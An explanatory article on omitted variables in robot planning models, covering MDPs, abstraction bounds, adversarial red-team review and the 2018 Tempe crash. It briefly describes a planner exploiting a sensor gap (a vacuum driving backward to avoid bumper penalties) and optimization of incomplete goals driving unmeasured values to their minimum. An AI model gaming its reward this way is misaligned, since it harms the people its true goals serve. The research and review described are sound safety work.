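# Missing Variables in Robot Planning Models and How Adversarial Review Finds Them

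## What a planning model is and what it leaves out

A planning model is the description of the world that a robot uses to choose what to do. It contains the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, and the predicted effects of each action. Before the robot moves, a program called a planner searches the model for actions that should reach the goal. The robot then acts in the real world, which is always more complicated than the model.

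Most of what engineers leave out of a planning model does not affect the task, but occasionally they leave out something that does. An omitted variable is a feature of the world that affects the outcome of an action but is missing from the model. It can cause a plan that works in the model to fail in a kitchen or a warehouse. One way to find omitted variables is adversarial review, in which people or programs look for errors and omissions in a model before anyone relies on it.

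### States, actions and goals

A state describes the world at one moment. In the simplest models it is a list of facts that are either true or false, such as whether the mug is on the counter and whether the robot's hand is empty. An action turns one state into another. For a state s in the set of states S and an action a in the set of actions A, the transition function T gives the predicted next state, T(s, a). The goal is a condition that the final state must meet, for example that the mug is in the sink. The standard definition in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* also includes a cost for each action, so that a planner can prefer lower-cost plans.

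Engineers usually describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects, which are the changes the model predicts. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, use picking up an object as their example. In simplified notation it looks like this:

```
pick (robot, object, location)

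  preconditions:  HandEmpty(robot)
                  At(robot, location)
                  At(object, location)

  effects:        not HandEmpty(robot)
                  Holding(robot, object)
                  not At(object, location)
```

A symbolic planner builds plans by linking action descriptions. Driving to the counter makes At(robot, counter) true, which permits the "pick" action. Picking up the mug makes Holding(robot, mug) true, which a later "place" action requires. In the model, anything that an action's effects do not mention stays the same.

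The description doesn't include the mug's weight, whether the handle is wet, or how the fingers should close. Some of these omissions are deliberate. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes descriptive models, which specify what might happen as a result of an action, from operational models, which specify how to perform the action and react to events along the way. Most planners use descriptive models because abstract preconditions and effects make it practical to search a very large number of states. The format goes back to an early system called STRIPS.

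### Markov decision processes

The pick action above has only one possible result, and real robots drop things. A Markov decision process, or MDP, allows for this by replacing the single predicted result with probabilities and the goal with a numerical reward. It has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S and A are the states and actions, as before.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world will be in state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s.
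- R(s, a) is the reward, a number measuring how good or bad it is to take action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The value V of a state under the best policy satisfies the equation

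V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best available action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads.

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to the sink and can go fast or slow. A safe delivery earns 10 points, and an accident (a dropped mug or a spill) loses 20. Going fast loses 1 point for time and succeeds 95 times in 100. Going slow loses 3 points and succeeds 99 times in 100. On average, going fast scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 7.5 points and going slow scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 − 3 = 6.7, so the best policy is to go fast.

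The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Anyone who writes down an MDP therefore assumes that its states contain everything relevant to what happens next. An omitted variable often breaks that assumption.

### Why every model is incomplete

Leaving things out of a model is not in itself a mistake. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, gives the example of orbits. To calculate how gravity moves the planets, astronomers treat each body as if all its mass sat at a single point. The calculation depends on this simplification and works very well. But a point has no surface, so the model cannot represent the difference between Europe and Asia, and reasoning about geography requires another model. Predicting an eclipse takes two models in turn, one that treats the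 Earth and Moon as point masses to find their orbits, and one that includes their sizes and shapes to find where the shadows fall.

Whether a model is good depends on its purpose, and an omission that is harmless in one setting can be fatal in another. Kuipers notes that a person predicting what will happen if he jumps off his garage roof can ignore air resistance. If he uses the same model for a jump from an airplane, it will predict no benefit from a parachute. Kuipers considers models especially dangerous when their predictions are mostly right, because people come to trust them and then meet an unusual case where the prediction is wrong.

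Kuipers distinguishes "known unknowns", quantities that the model represents but whose values are uncertain, from "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that the model does not represent at all. The planning problems in *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can ask for the information they lack, contain known unknowns. *QuestBench* withholds some facts about the starting state of complete problems, so that several starting states remain possible. The solver can ask about a missing fact because the problem already represents it. A partially observable MDP also deals with known unknowns. The robot keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and updates it after every observation. This works for a mug that may or may not be full, provided that "full" is one of the facts in the model.

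In Xiao and colleagues' formal description, the robot plans with a model M, while its surroundings follow an unknown true model that has the same actions but may have additional objects, facts or effects. For example, a household robot's model may include an action for pressing the plus button on a microwave but not how much heating time one press adds.

Engineers leave some factors out of a planning model by oversight and others on purpose. For example, an engineer may know that floors can be wet but leave out friction because the warehouse is normally dry. Kuipers points out that the robot's inferences lack the factor either way. A deliberate omission is therefore still an unknown unknown for the robot, and the people who later use the robot probably don't know about it. A list of deliberate omissions is worth handing over with the model, since neither the operator nor a reviewer can recover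 it from the model's predictions.

### The qualification and ramification problems

Researchers in artificial intelligence concluded decades ago that no engineer, however patient, could write everything down, and they named two of the reasons.

The qualification problem concerns the preconditions of an action. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) gave the example of crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of others. McCarthy also imagined giving someone the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. The solver suggests using a bridge upstream, then a helicopter. After hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The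 puzzle's wording doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

McCarthy argued that a probabilistic model can't account for bridges and sea monsters by treating them as improbable, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider a sea monster at all. The monster is therefore not in the sample space, the set of outcomes that receive probabilities. Likewise, an MDP with no state in which something has swallowed the boat assigns that outcome no probability, rather than a low one.

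The best-known example is a potato in the tailpipe, which stops a car from starting even though no driver checks for one. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) explains why adding "no potato in the tailpipe" to the list of preconditions does not work. A robot would then have to rule out the potato and every other conceivable obstacle before it could count on starting the car. Even after the robot inspected the pipe, someone could block it before the robot reached the car door. Logicians instead add a general condition, such as "nothing abnormal is wrong with the gripper", and assume that it holds until there is evidence against it. The model can then represent a failure that nobody listed in advance, but the general condition does not help anyone foresee that failure.

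Thielscher also separates obstacles that make an action impossible from those that let it go ahead without its usual effect. For example, a robot cannot lift a block glued to the table, but it may lift a loose block and drop it on the way. The dropped block is the more dangerous case for planning, because a robot that does not check the result may continue its plan as though it were still holding the block.

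The ramification problem is that actions have indirect effects, and no list of them is ever complete. *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) discusses a suitcase that opens once both of its locks are open. If the left lock is already open and someone opens the right one, the suitcase opens as an indirect effect. A planner that assumes everything else stays the same will conclude that the suitcase is still closed. The pick action has the same weakness. If the robot picks up a tray with a glass on it, the glass stays on the counter in the model. An engineer can add a rule that objects on a tray move with the tray, but only after thinking of it.

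Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could write it. His argument rests on a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

If a model becomes ten times as complex, it needs about ten times as much data to keep its error rate the same. Complexity grows quickly with the number of facts in the model. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 possible states and thirty give more than a billion, and a full table of transition probabilities needs entries for every state. Engineers avoid the full table by assuming that each effect depends on only a few facts, but this assumption also leaves things out. Every added variable requires more data, and one that makes no difference to the task can make the model's predictions worse. Dietterich concludes that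 every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

### Four kinds of fault

A plan may fail because the model omits a variable, but the cause may also be easier to fix. Dietterich treats explicit errors in a model, unmodeled aspects of the world and badly specified goals as separate problems. Explicit errors can usefully be divided further into wrong values and wrong probabilities. The mug example shows all four faults.

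| Fault | Example | Does more data of the same kind repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The model has the mug on the counter, but it is on the shelf | Usually |
| Wrong probability | The model gives a fast carry a 95% chance of success, but the true figure is 90% | Yes |
| Missing variable | The model has no entry for whether the mug is full | No |
| Incomplete goal | The reward ignores a glass that the robot's arm knocks over on the way | No |

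"The same kind" here means more records of the same three things: where the mug appeared to be, how fast the robot went, and whether there was an accident.

A second look at the counter normally corrects a wrong value, unless the sensor is faulty. A badly calibrated camera will give the same wrong position in a thousand readings.

Repeated trials can correct wrong probabilities. If fast carries succeed only 90% of the time, they are worth 6.0 points, less than the 6.7 for going slowly, so the error leads the robot to choose the wrong action. After 100 fast carries, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 3 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is about 0.3. As the estimate approaches the true rate, the robot switches to going slowly.

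Now suppose that the 95% is accurate but mixes two situations. Nine mugs in ten are empty, and fast carries of these succeed 99% of the time. The tenth is full, and fast carries of full mugs succeed only 59% of the time. The average is exactly 95%, so recording more carries would only confirm it. For a full mug, though, a fast carry is worth 0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 20 − 1 = −3.3 points, while a slow one is still worth 6.7 if going slowly is as safe with full mugs as with empty ones. The robot will keep carrying full mugs fast until someone adds a variable for fullness and a way to sense it. The old records may contain a hint, for example if accidents cluster after breakfast, but they do not identify the cause.

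An incomplete goal is a different problem, because the model's predictions may be perfect. The robot may correctly predict that its arm will knock over the glass and do it anyway, because its reward function doesn't penalize broken glass. Data about what happens is not enough to determine what people want. Dietterich gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. If the car follows the instruction literally, it could break laws and injure pedestrians.

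In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how much can depend on one missing term in a goal. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves four years. If the goal counts only years in jail, each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve three years. Kuipers then adds one point for staying silent and subtracts one for testifying, to represent the value of being trustworthy. With each year in jail counting as minus one, staying silent now scores 0 if the other prisoner stays silent and −3 if the other testifies, while testifying scores −1 and −4. Each prisoner now does better by staying silent, although the model still predicts the same prison terms for each pair of choices.

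### What adversarial review means

If more data of the same kind cannot supply a missing variable, a person or program has to propose it. Adversarial review is meant to produce such proposals. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025), a project of NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan, takes its terms for this review from the military and computer security. A red team challenges the model, and a blue team maintains and revises it. Either team can include both people and programs. The red team might ask whether the robot can satisfy an action's preconditions, or whether the action will have the effects specified in the model. The aim is to find a model with more information about doing the task safely than the current one has.

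Such a review differs from an attack on the robot because the reviewer reports a weakness so that the blue team can repair it. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) is about people tricking AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, and those attackers gain from leaving the weakness in place. The danger under review can also arise without anyone intending harm, since a wet floor or a full mug can make a plan fail.

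Reviewers' own models of the world are also incomplete. Sheetz and colleagues state that repeated red teaming does not by itself solve the problem of unknown unknowns, though each round is another chance to question an assumption.

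## Choosing which variables to leave out

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the size of the model, so engineers leave out some variables they know about. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The model has five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no variables, such as whether the robot has coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no variables would bring the total to 409,600.

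Dropping k yes-or-no variables divides the number of states by 2ᵏ and can cut the solving time by an even larger factor. In each round, policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, solves a set of equations, one per state, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of states. Dropping one yes-or-no variable therefore cuts the work per round to about an eighth.

Boutilier and colleagues note that experts in operations research often build such models by hand and ignore features they consider irrelevant. The experts may well be right, but a reviewer can't easily check their choices. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier give a procedure for choosing which features to leave out that anyone can repeat.

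### Working backward from the goal

The procedure starts from what the robot is supposed to achieve:

1. List the variables in the goal or reward.
2. For each variable on the list, find the action effects that can change it. Add every variable that determines whether those effects happen or how likely they are.
3. Repeat step 2 for the new variables until there is nothing left to add.
4. Delete all the other variables from the model.

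Dearden and Boutilier's example is a robot that buys coffee across the street and brings it to a user in an office. The model has six yes-or-no variables: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has coffee, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether the user has coffee, and whether it is raining. Together they make 64 states. The robot has four actions, all of which sometimes fail.

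| Action | What it can change | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Robot's location | Robot's location |
| Move | Whether the robot is wet | Rain, umbrella |
| Buy coffee | Whether the robot has coffee | Robot's location |
| Get umbrella | Whether the robot has the umbrella | Robot's location |
| Deliver coffee | Whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee | Robot's location, whether the robot has coffee |

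The reward is 0.8 when the user has coffee, plus 0.2 when the robot is dry. Suppose the engineer judges only the user's coffee important enough to list in step 1. Delivering coffee depends on the robot's location and on whether it has coffee, so the engineer adds both. Buying coffee and moving between buildings depend only on location, which is already listed. The procedure stops with three variables and 8 states, and the engineer deletes rain, umbrella and wetness.

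The result depends largely on the starting list. If the engineer had also listed staying dry, step 2 would have added rain and the umbrella, and all six variables would have stayed. To choose a starting list, Dearden and Boutilier look at how much the reward can still vary once a variable's value is known. The reward can vary by 0.2 once we know whether the user has coffee, and by 0.8 once we know whether the robot is wet, so coffee goes on the list first.

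In the coffee example, solving the small model took 2% of the time needed to solve the full model, and the resulting policy chose a best action in 63 of the 64 states. In the remaining state, the robot should fetch the umbrella before going out in the rain, but it goes straight for the coffee. Dearden and Boutilier admit that the result was partly luck. Once the user has coffee, all actions have equal value in the small model, and the program happened to pick a harmless one. If it had picked "move", the robot would have kept crossing the street in the rain for no reason.

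They also prove a limit on how much such a policy can lose. Let δ be the widest range of rewards among full states that the small model treats as one state. With a discount factor γ, the loss from any starting state is at most

γδ / (1 − γ)

In the coffee example, δ is 0.2 and γ is 0.95, so the limit is 3.8, while the best states are worth 20. If the starting list includes every variable in the reward, δ is zero and the smaller model loses nothing.

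A larger, 2,048-state version of the coffee problem shows what engineers lose as they drop more variables. State values in the full model ranged from 22.4 to 42.0.

| States in the model | Seconds to solve | Average loss | Largest loss | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,588 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 9.7 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |

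The 256-state model is a good trade-off between size and loss, but the 32-state model is a poor one because its largest loss equals the whole range between the worst and best states. In a second test, about machining and joining two parts, the procedure produced only one simplified model, which reduced 512 states to 32. Its average loss was 6 points on a scale of 20.

The procedure takes the reward as given, so a fault in the reward can lead to a poor choice of variables. For example, the robot that knocked over a glass had no term for broken glass in its reward. The procedure deletes the glass from the model unless it obstructs the mug, and the robot then can't predict the accident. A starting list of variables should therefore cover outcomes that people would object to, as well as the task.

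### Checking that plans still work

When an engineer deletes a variable from a symbolic model, every precondition that mentions it disappears too. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) give the example of a rover whose way is blocked by rocks. In the full model, no plan reaches the goal. When the rocks are left out of the model, the planner easily finds one. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that every plan that succeeds in the full model still succeeds in the simpler one, but the simpler one may also allow plans that fail in the full model.

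A simplification is safe in this respect if the robot can always fill in the details of an abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang named this condition in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). The property holds if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, a planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without going back to choose a different abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang also found conditions on the action descriptions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. But in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call the property a strong requirement that practical problems don't often meet.

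A plan that works in an abstract model can fail on a real robot because the model omits an ordinary hardware detail. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) compares two robots that look identical in an abstract model, since both can drive around, pick things up and put them down. One, a household robot called CAESAR, has to calibrate its arm before using it. Calibration involves swinging the arm around, so CAESAR must not do it near an obstacle. The abstract plan "drive to the table, pick up the cup" leaves CAESAR beside the table with an uncalibrated arm. It can't fix this during the second step, because it should have calibrated before the first. The other, a logistics robot, has a camera that needs time to start up and can interfere with a sensor on the equipment the robot serves. An engineer who tested the abstract model on one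 of these robots would learn little about whether it suits the other.

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, set out a stricter test in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. The designer supplies a detailed model, an abstract model and a mapping between them. The mapping assigns each abstract action a small program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact a condition in the detailed model. To show that the abstraction is sound, the designer has to prove three things:

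- Everything the abstract model states about the starting situation is true in the detailed model.
- After any sequence of abstract actions, the preconditions of each abstract action hold exactly when the robot can carry out the corresponding program.
- The program has the effects that the abstract model predicts.

If all three conditions hold, every plan that provably reaches the goal in the abstract model has a detailed version that also reaches it. The planner can also work out the details one step at a time without backtracking, which shrinks the search by a factor that grows exponentially with plan length.

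Their example is a delivery from a warehouse to a café. In the detailed model, the truck cannot take the roads along route B in bad weather or with an express shipment. The abstract model replaces weather and shipment type with a single variable, "priority", which is true if either condition holds, and a rule that priority shipments may not use route B. Merging the two variables is harmless because they rule out the same route. If "priority" were dropped as well, the planner could send an express shipment by route B, the truck would have no legal way to drive it, and the second check would fail.

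A sound abstraction can still have gaps. The abstract model in the example doesn't record whether this shipment has priority, so it leaves open whether route B would work, which the detailed model settles. The planner can instead use another route that it can prove will work. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstraction complete if it settles everything about the abstract actions and facts that the detailed model settles. Someone judging whether a robot is safe should check soundness first, because an unsound model may cause the planner to trust a bad plan, while an incomplete one may cause it to overlook a good plan.

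A robot can leave out different variables at different steps of a task. In Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues' *REBA* (2018), a robot makes its overall plan with a coarse model and then, for each step, selects only the relevant part of a linked detailed model. A robot fetching a textbook from the library first plans in terms of rooms. While driving to the library, it considers the patches of floor it has to cross and ignores the book. This keeps each calculation small without permanently discarding details, but an engineer still has to include those details in the detailed model.

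### Limiting the loss

A plan can pass these tests and still be a bad choice. For example, a robot that falls over and delivers its tray an hour late has still reached its goal. To detect this kind of failure, the engineer has to compare how good the outcomes are.

Step 2 of the backward procedure keeps every variable with any influence, however slight, and in a real building that could be a very long list. Dearden and Boutilier therefore tried dropping variables with weak influence as well, but found this much harder to do safely. The harm from dropping a variable depends on how much it changes the probability of an outcome, multiplied by what is at stake. A variable that raises the chance of a mishap by one percentage point may be negligible if the mishap delays the robot by a minute and essential if it injures someone. To know what is at stake, the engineer needs the values of the states,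 but calculating them requires solving the full model, which was too big to solve. The engineer can instead assume the largest difference in value that the rewards allow, which is safe but only permits dropping variables with very small effects.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give a bound in terms of action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Suppose an engineer merges states only when, for every action, their action values differ by at most ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy that is best in the merged model satisfies

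V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

for every state s of the full model. Here V*(s) is the value under the best possible policy and V(s) is the value under the policy from the merged model.

The proof has three steps. First, merging states changes each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because small, discounted errors from later steps add up. Second, when the robot compares two actions, it may overestimate one by this amount and underestimate the other by the same amount, so the action it chooses can be worse by up to twice as much. Third, the robot may make such a choice at every step, which adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

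To build the merged model, the engineer has to take a weighted average over the states in each group. The bound holds for any weights, so it still applies when unrepresentative training data, such as data with too few wet floors, make the weights wrong.

The test is also demanding. No state can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is useless once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.95, the maximum value is 20. An ε of 0.001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.8, but at ε = 0.025 the bound is already 20, the most that could be lost anyway.

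Abel and colleagues also cover comparing rewards and transition probabilities instead of action values, which is easier because it doesn't require solving the full model. The guarantee is then far weaker, and it weakens further as the number of states grows. For 64 states and the same γ, ε would have to be below about 0.00002 for their formula to guarantee anything. Two states with nearly identical transition probabilities can still differ in value if the small difference changes the chance of reaching a very good or very bad state.

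### The wet corridor

A robot carries a tray by either a short corridor, which takes 1 minute, or a long one, which takes 2. When the floor is wet, the robot falls on 30% of short trips, and a fall costs 60 minutes. It never falls otherwise. The expected times are:

- short corridor, dry floor: 1 minute
- short corridor, wet floor: 1 + 0.30 × 60 = 19 minutes
- long corridor: 2 minutes

The engineers collected their training data in a building where the floor was wet 1% of the time. If their model has no variable for wetness, it contains only the overall fall rate, 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. It predicts that the short corridor takes 1 + 0.003 × 60 = 1.18 minutes, so the robot always goes that way. The prediction is accurate in the training building, and always taking the short corridor is the best the robot can do there without sensing the floor.

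The same robot then moves to a building where the floor is wet 20% of the time. Its model still predicts an average of 1.18 minutes, but the true average is 1 + 0.20 × 0.30 × 60 = 4.6 minutes. A robot that can sense wetness and represents it in its model takes the short corridor when the floor is dry and the long one when it is wet, and averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 minutes.

| How often the floor is wet | Always short | Always long | Sense the floor and choose |
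|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 min | 2 min | 1.01 min |
| 5.6% (1 trip in 18) | 2.00 min | 2 min | 1.06 min |
| 20% | 4.60 min | 2 min | 1.20 min |

With new data from the second building, the fall rate in the model would rise to 6%, the robot would switch to the long corridor, and the average would drop from 4.6 minutes to 2. Reducing it further to 1.2 minutes would require adding the missing variable to the model and a wet-floor sensor to the robot. Even a sensor that misses one wet floor in ten would bring the average down to 0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.02 × 19 = 1.54 minutes, provided it never gives a false alarm.

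Leaving wetness out was defensible in the first building, where sensing it would have saved only about ten seconds a trip. The table shows that in a building where the floor is wet on more than 1 trip in 18, leaving it out makes the robot use the wrong corridor. An engineer who drops a variable can write down the condition that justified dropping it, in this case "floor wet on fewer than 1 trip in 18", so that the next operator can check it against their own building.

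If the engineers begin with a model that includes wetness, the tests show that removing it is risky. Working backward from trip time leads them to falls and then to wetness, so the procedure keeps wetness. The value-loss bound is also large. Wet and dry floors differ by 18 minutes in the expected time for the short corridor, so ε is 18. For a single trip with no later decisions, γ can be 0, and the bound on the loss is 2 × 18 = 36 minutes. (Measuring in minutes instead of on a scale from 0 to 1 multiplies both sides of the bound by the same number.) The actual loss on a wet floor is 19 − 2 = 17 minutes. Both figures are large for a trip that should take one or two minutes, and neither depends on how often the floor was wet in training.

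### Variables that nobody wrote down

All of these tests compare a simple model with a fuller one, so they can catch a variable that an engineer removed but not one that was never in the fuller model.

Suppose nobody on the team thought of wet floors, so even their most detailed model has only a route, a fall rate and a trip time. Working backward from trip time, the procedure stops at falls, because in this model they depend only on the route. Banihashemi and colleagues' test takes the detailed model as given, and every abstract plan has a valid counterpart in it. In the value-loss bound, a wet corridor and a dry one are the same state, so their action values don't differ and ε is zero. The formula then guarantees that the robot loses nothing, even though it would still average 4.6 minutes a trip in the second building.

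## How a missing variable leads to failure

A missing variable does no harm until the robot acts on a plan whose success depends on it. The resulting failure can be obvious or very hard to recognize. A robot that stops at a locked door will probably get help within minutes, but one that carries full mugs too fast may spill drinks for months before anyone connects the spills with its model.

### Five kinds of failure

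The easiest failure to recognize is a plan that the robot can't carry out. For example, its model might record whether a door is open but have no variable for whether it is locked. The planner finds a route through the door, the robot turns the handle, and the door stays shut. In this kind of failure, all of an action's preconditions hold in the model, but the robot still can't perform it. The failure wastes time, but the robot's sensors usually detect it, and the engineer knows which action to examine.

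In a silent failure, the robot finishes its plan and its model records success, but the outcome is bad. A robot vacuum whose model contains only floor, dirt and obstacles may drive through a pet's mess, spread it around the room and record the whole area as clean. Kuipers gives an example from health care, where an insurance company used the cost of treatment to measure the severity of disease. Minority patients had received less treatment for equally severe disease, so the model rated their diseases as milder. Checking its predictions against later bills would not have exposed the error, because unequal treatment would have lowered those bills too. Silent failures have to be detected from outside the model, for example through a complaint, an extra sensor or a person who inspects a sample of finished jobs.

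A side effect is a change that the goal neither requires nor rules out. For example, a warehouse robot might wedge open the door of a cold store to save time on its next trip. It delivers every crate on schedule, but the food in the cold store spoils. Inspecting the delivered crates would not reveal the problem. The damage appears near the robot's route, and whoever finds it may not suspect the robot.

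A model can also fail because someone uses it outside the conditions where its simplifications held, as when the tray-carrying robot moved to a building with wetter floors. The sign is that prediction errors grow after a change of site, season, speed or load. An overall average can hide this growth, so engineers need to compare errors by place and date.

In the last kind of failure, the people around the robot stop checking its model because it is right almost every time. Suppose an omission matters on one trip in 5,000 and a supervisor watches 20 trips a day. The supervisor will wait an average of 250 working days to see a failure, and may have stopped paying attention by then. The signs that checking has stopped are unread logs, unwatched video and supervisors reassigned to other work.

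### Why optimization makes omissions worse

A planner selects the plan with the highest predicted value, but that prediction can be high because the model is wrong about the plan. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 10 points, and the model's estimates contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will have an average estimate of about 12.5. With 1,000 plans, that rises to about 13.2. Searching more plans therefore increases the amount by which the planner overestimates its chosen plan. The same thing can happen when a planner uses a learned world model.

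Errors from a missing variable are often worse than random ones because they favor one type of plan. If a model leaves out spills, it overrates every plan that moves a full mug quickly but none that move it slowly. A planner designed to save time will then pick the plans that the model overrates.

The best plan in a model also tends to lie at the edge of what the model allows. The shortest path around a table passes as close to the corner as the planner permits. If the robot's tray sticks out 5 centimeters beyond the outline in the model, it may hit the corner, whereas a path half a meter away would be safe. Engineers usually collect most of their data during ordinary operation, so they have the least evidence about what happens at these limits.

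A planner may exploit a gap in the robot's sensors. For example, a robot vacuum might earn points for speed and lose points whenever something presses its front bumper. If it has no rear bumper, it can score well by driving backward, because hitting furniture that way loses no points.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimizing an incomplete goal must cause harm. In its mathematical model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. The robot's goal includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't raise all of them indefinitely.

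Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal does mention, and get a higher score. The state would therefore not be the best one for the robot's goal.

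Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal because the other two are harder to measure. The table works through this case with a starting point chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

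| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the incomplete goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system raises both its score and the true value. A trial stopped midway would be a success, so the designers might reasonably let the system continue. The score then keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

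In the table, the minimum of zero limits the damage. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every value u, the set of achievable states worth at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough to do the damage.

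If both conditions hold, then for any value u, however low, fully optimizing any incomplete goal of this kind eventually brings the true value down to u or below, regardless of the optimization method.

Diminishing returns are one reason the first condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra value it provides per unit of resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

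Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is the true value and C is the use of resources. When U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every increase uses at least some fixed amount of resources, the first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases and eventually approaches zero. In other words, the robot keeps putting resources into things that people already have plenty of, and takes resources from things that are becoming scarce.

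The theorems concern goals, so they apply even to a robot that predicts everything correctly. They matter for missing variables because a reward can't refer to something the model doesn't represent. But they depend on competition for resources. A delivery robot gains nothing by damaging the paintings on the wall, but it competes with people for floor space and can save time by passing very close to them. A reviewer can therefore look for things the robot could use up or sacrifice to get a better score, such as space, quiet, battery charge or people's time.

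### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

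The software detected each object with radar, cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then labeled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was.

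Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. The woman's label changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
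| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software recognized an emergency.

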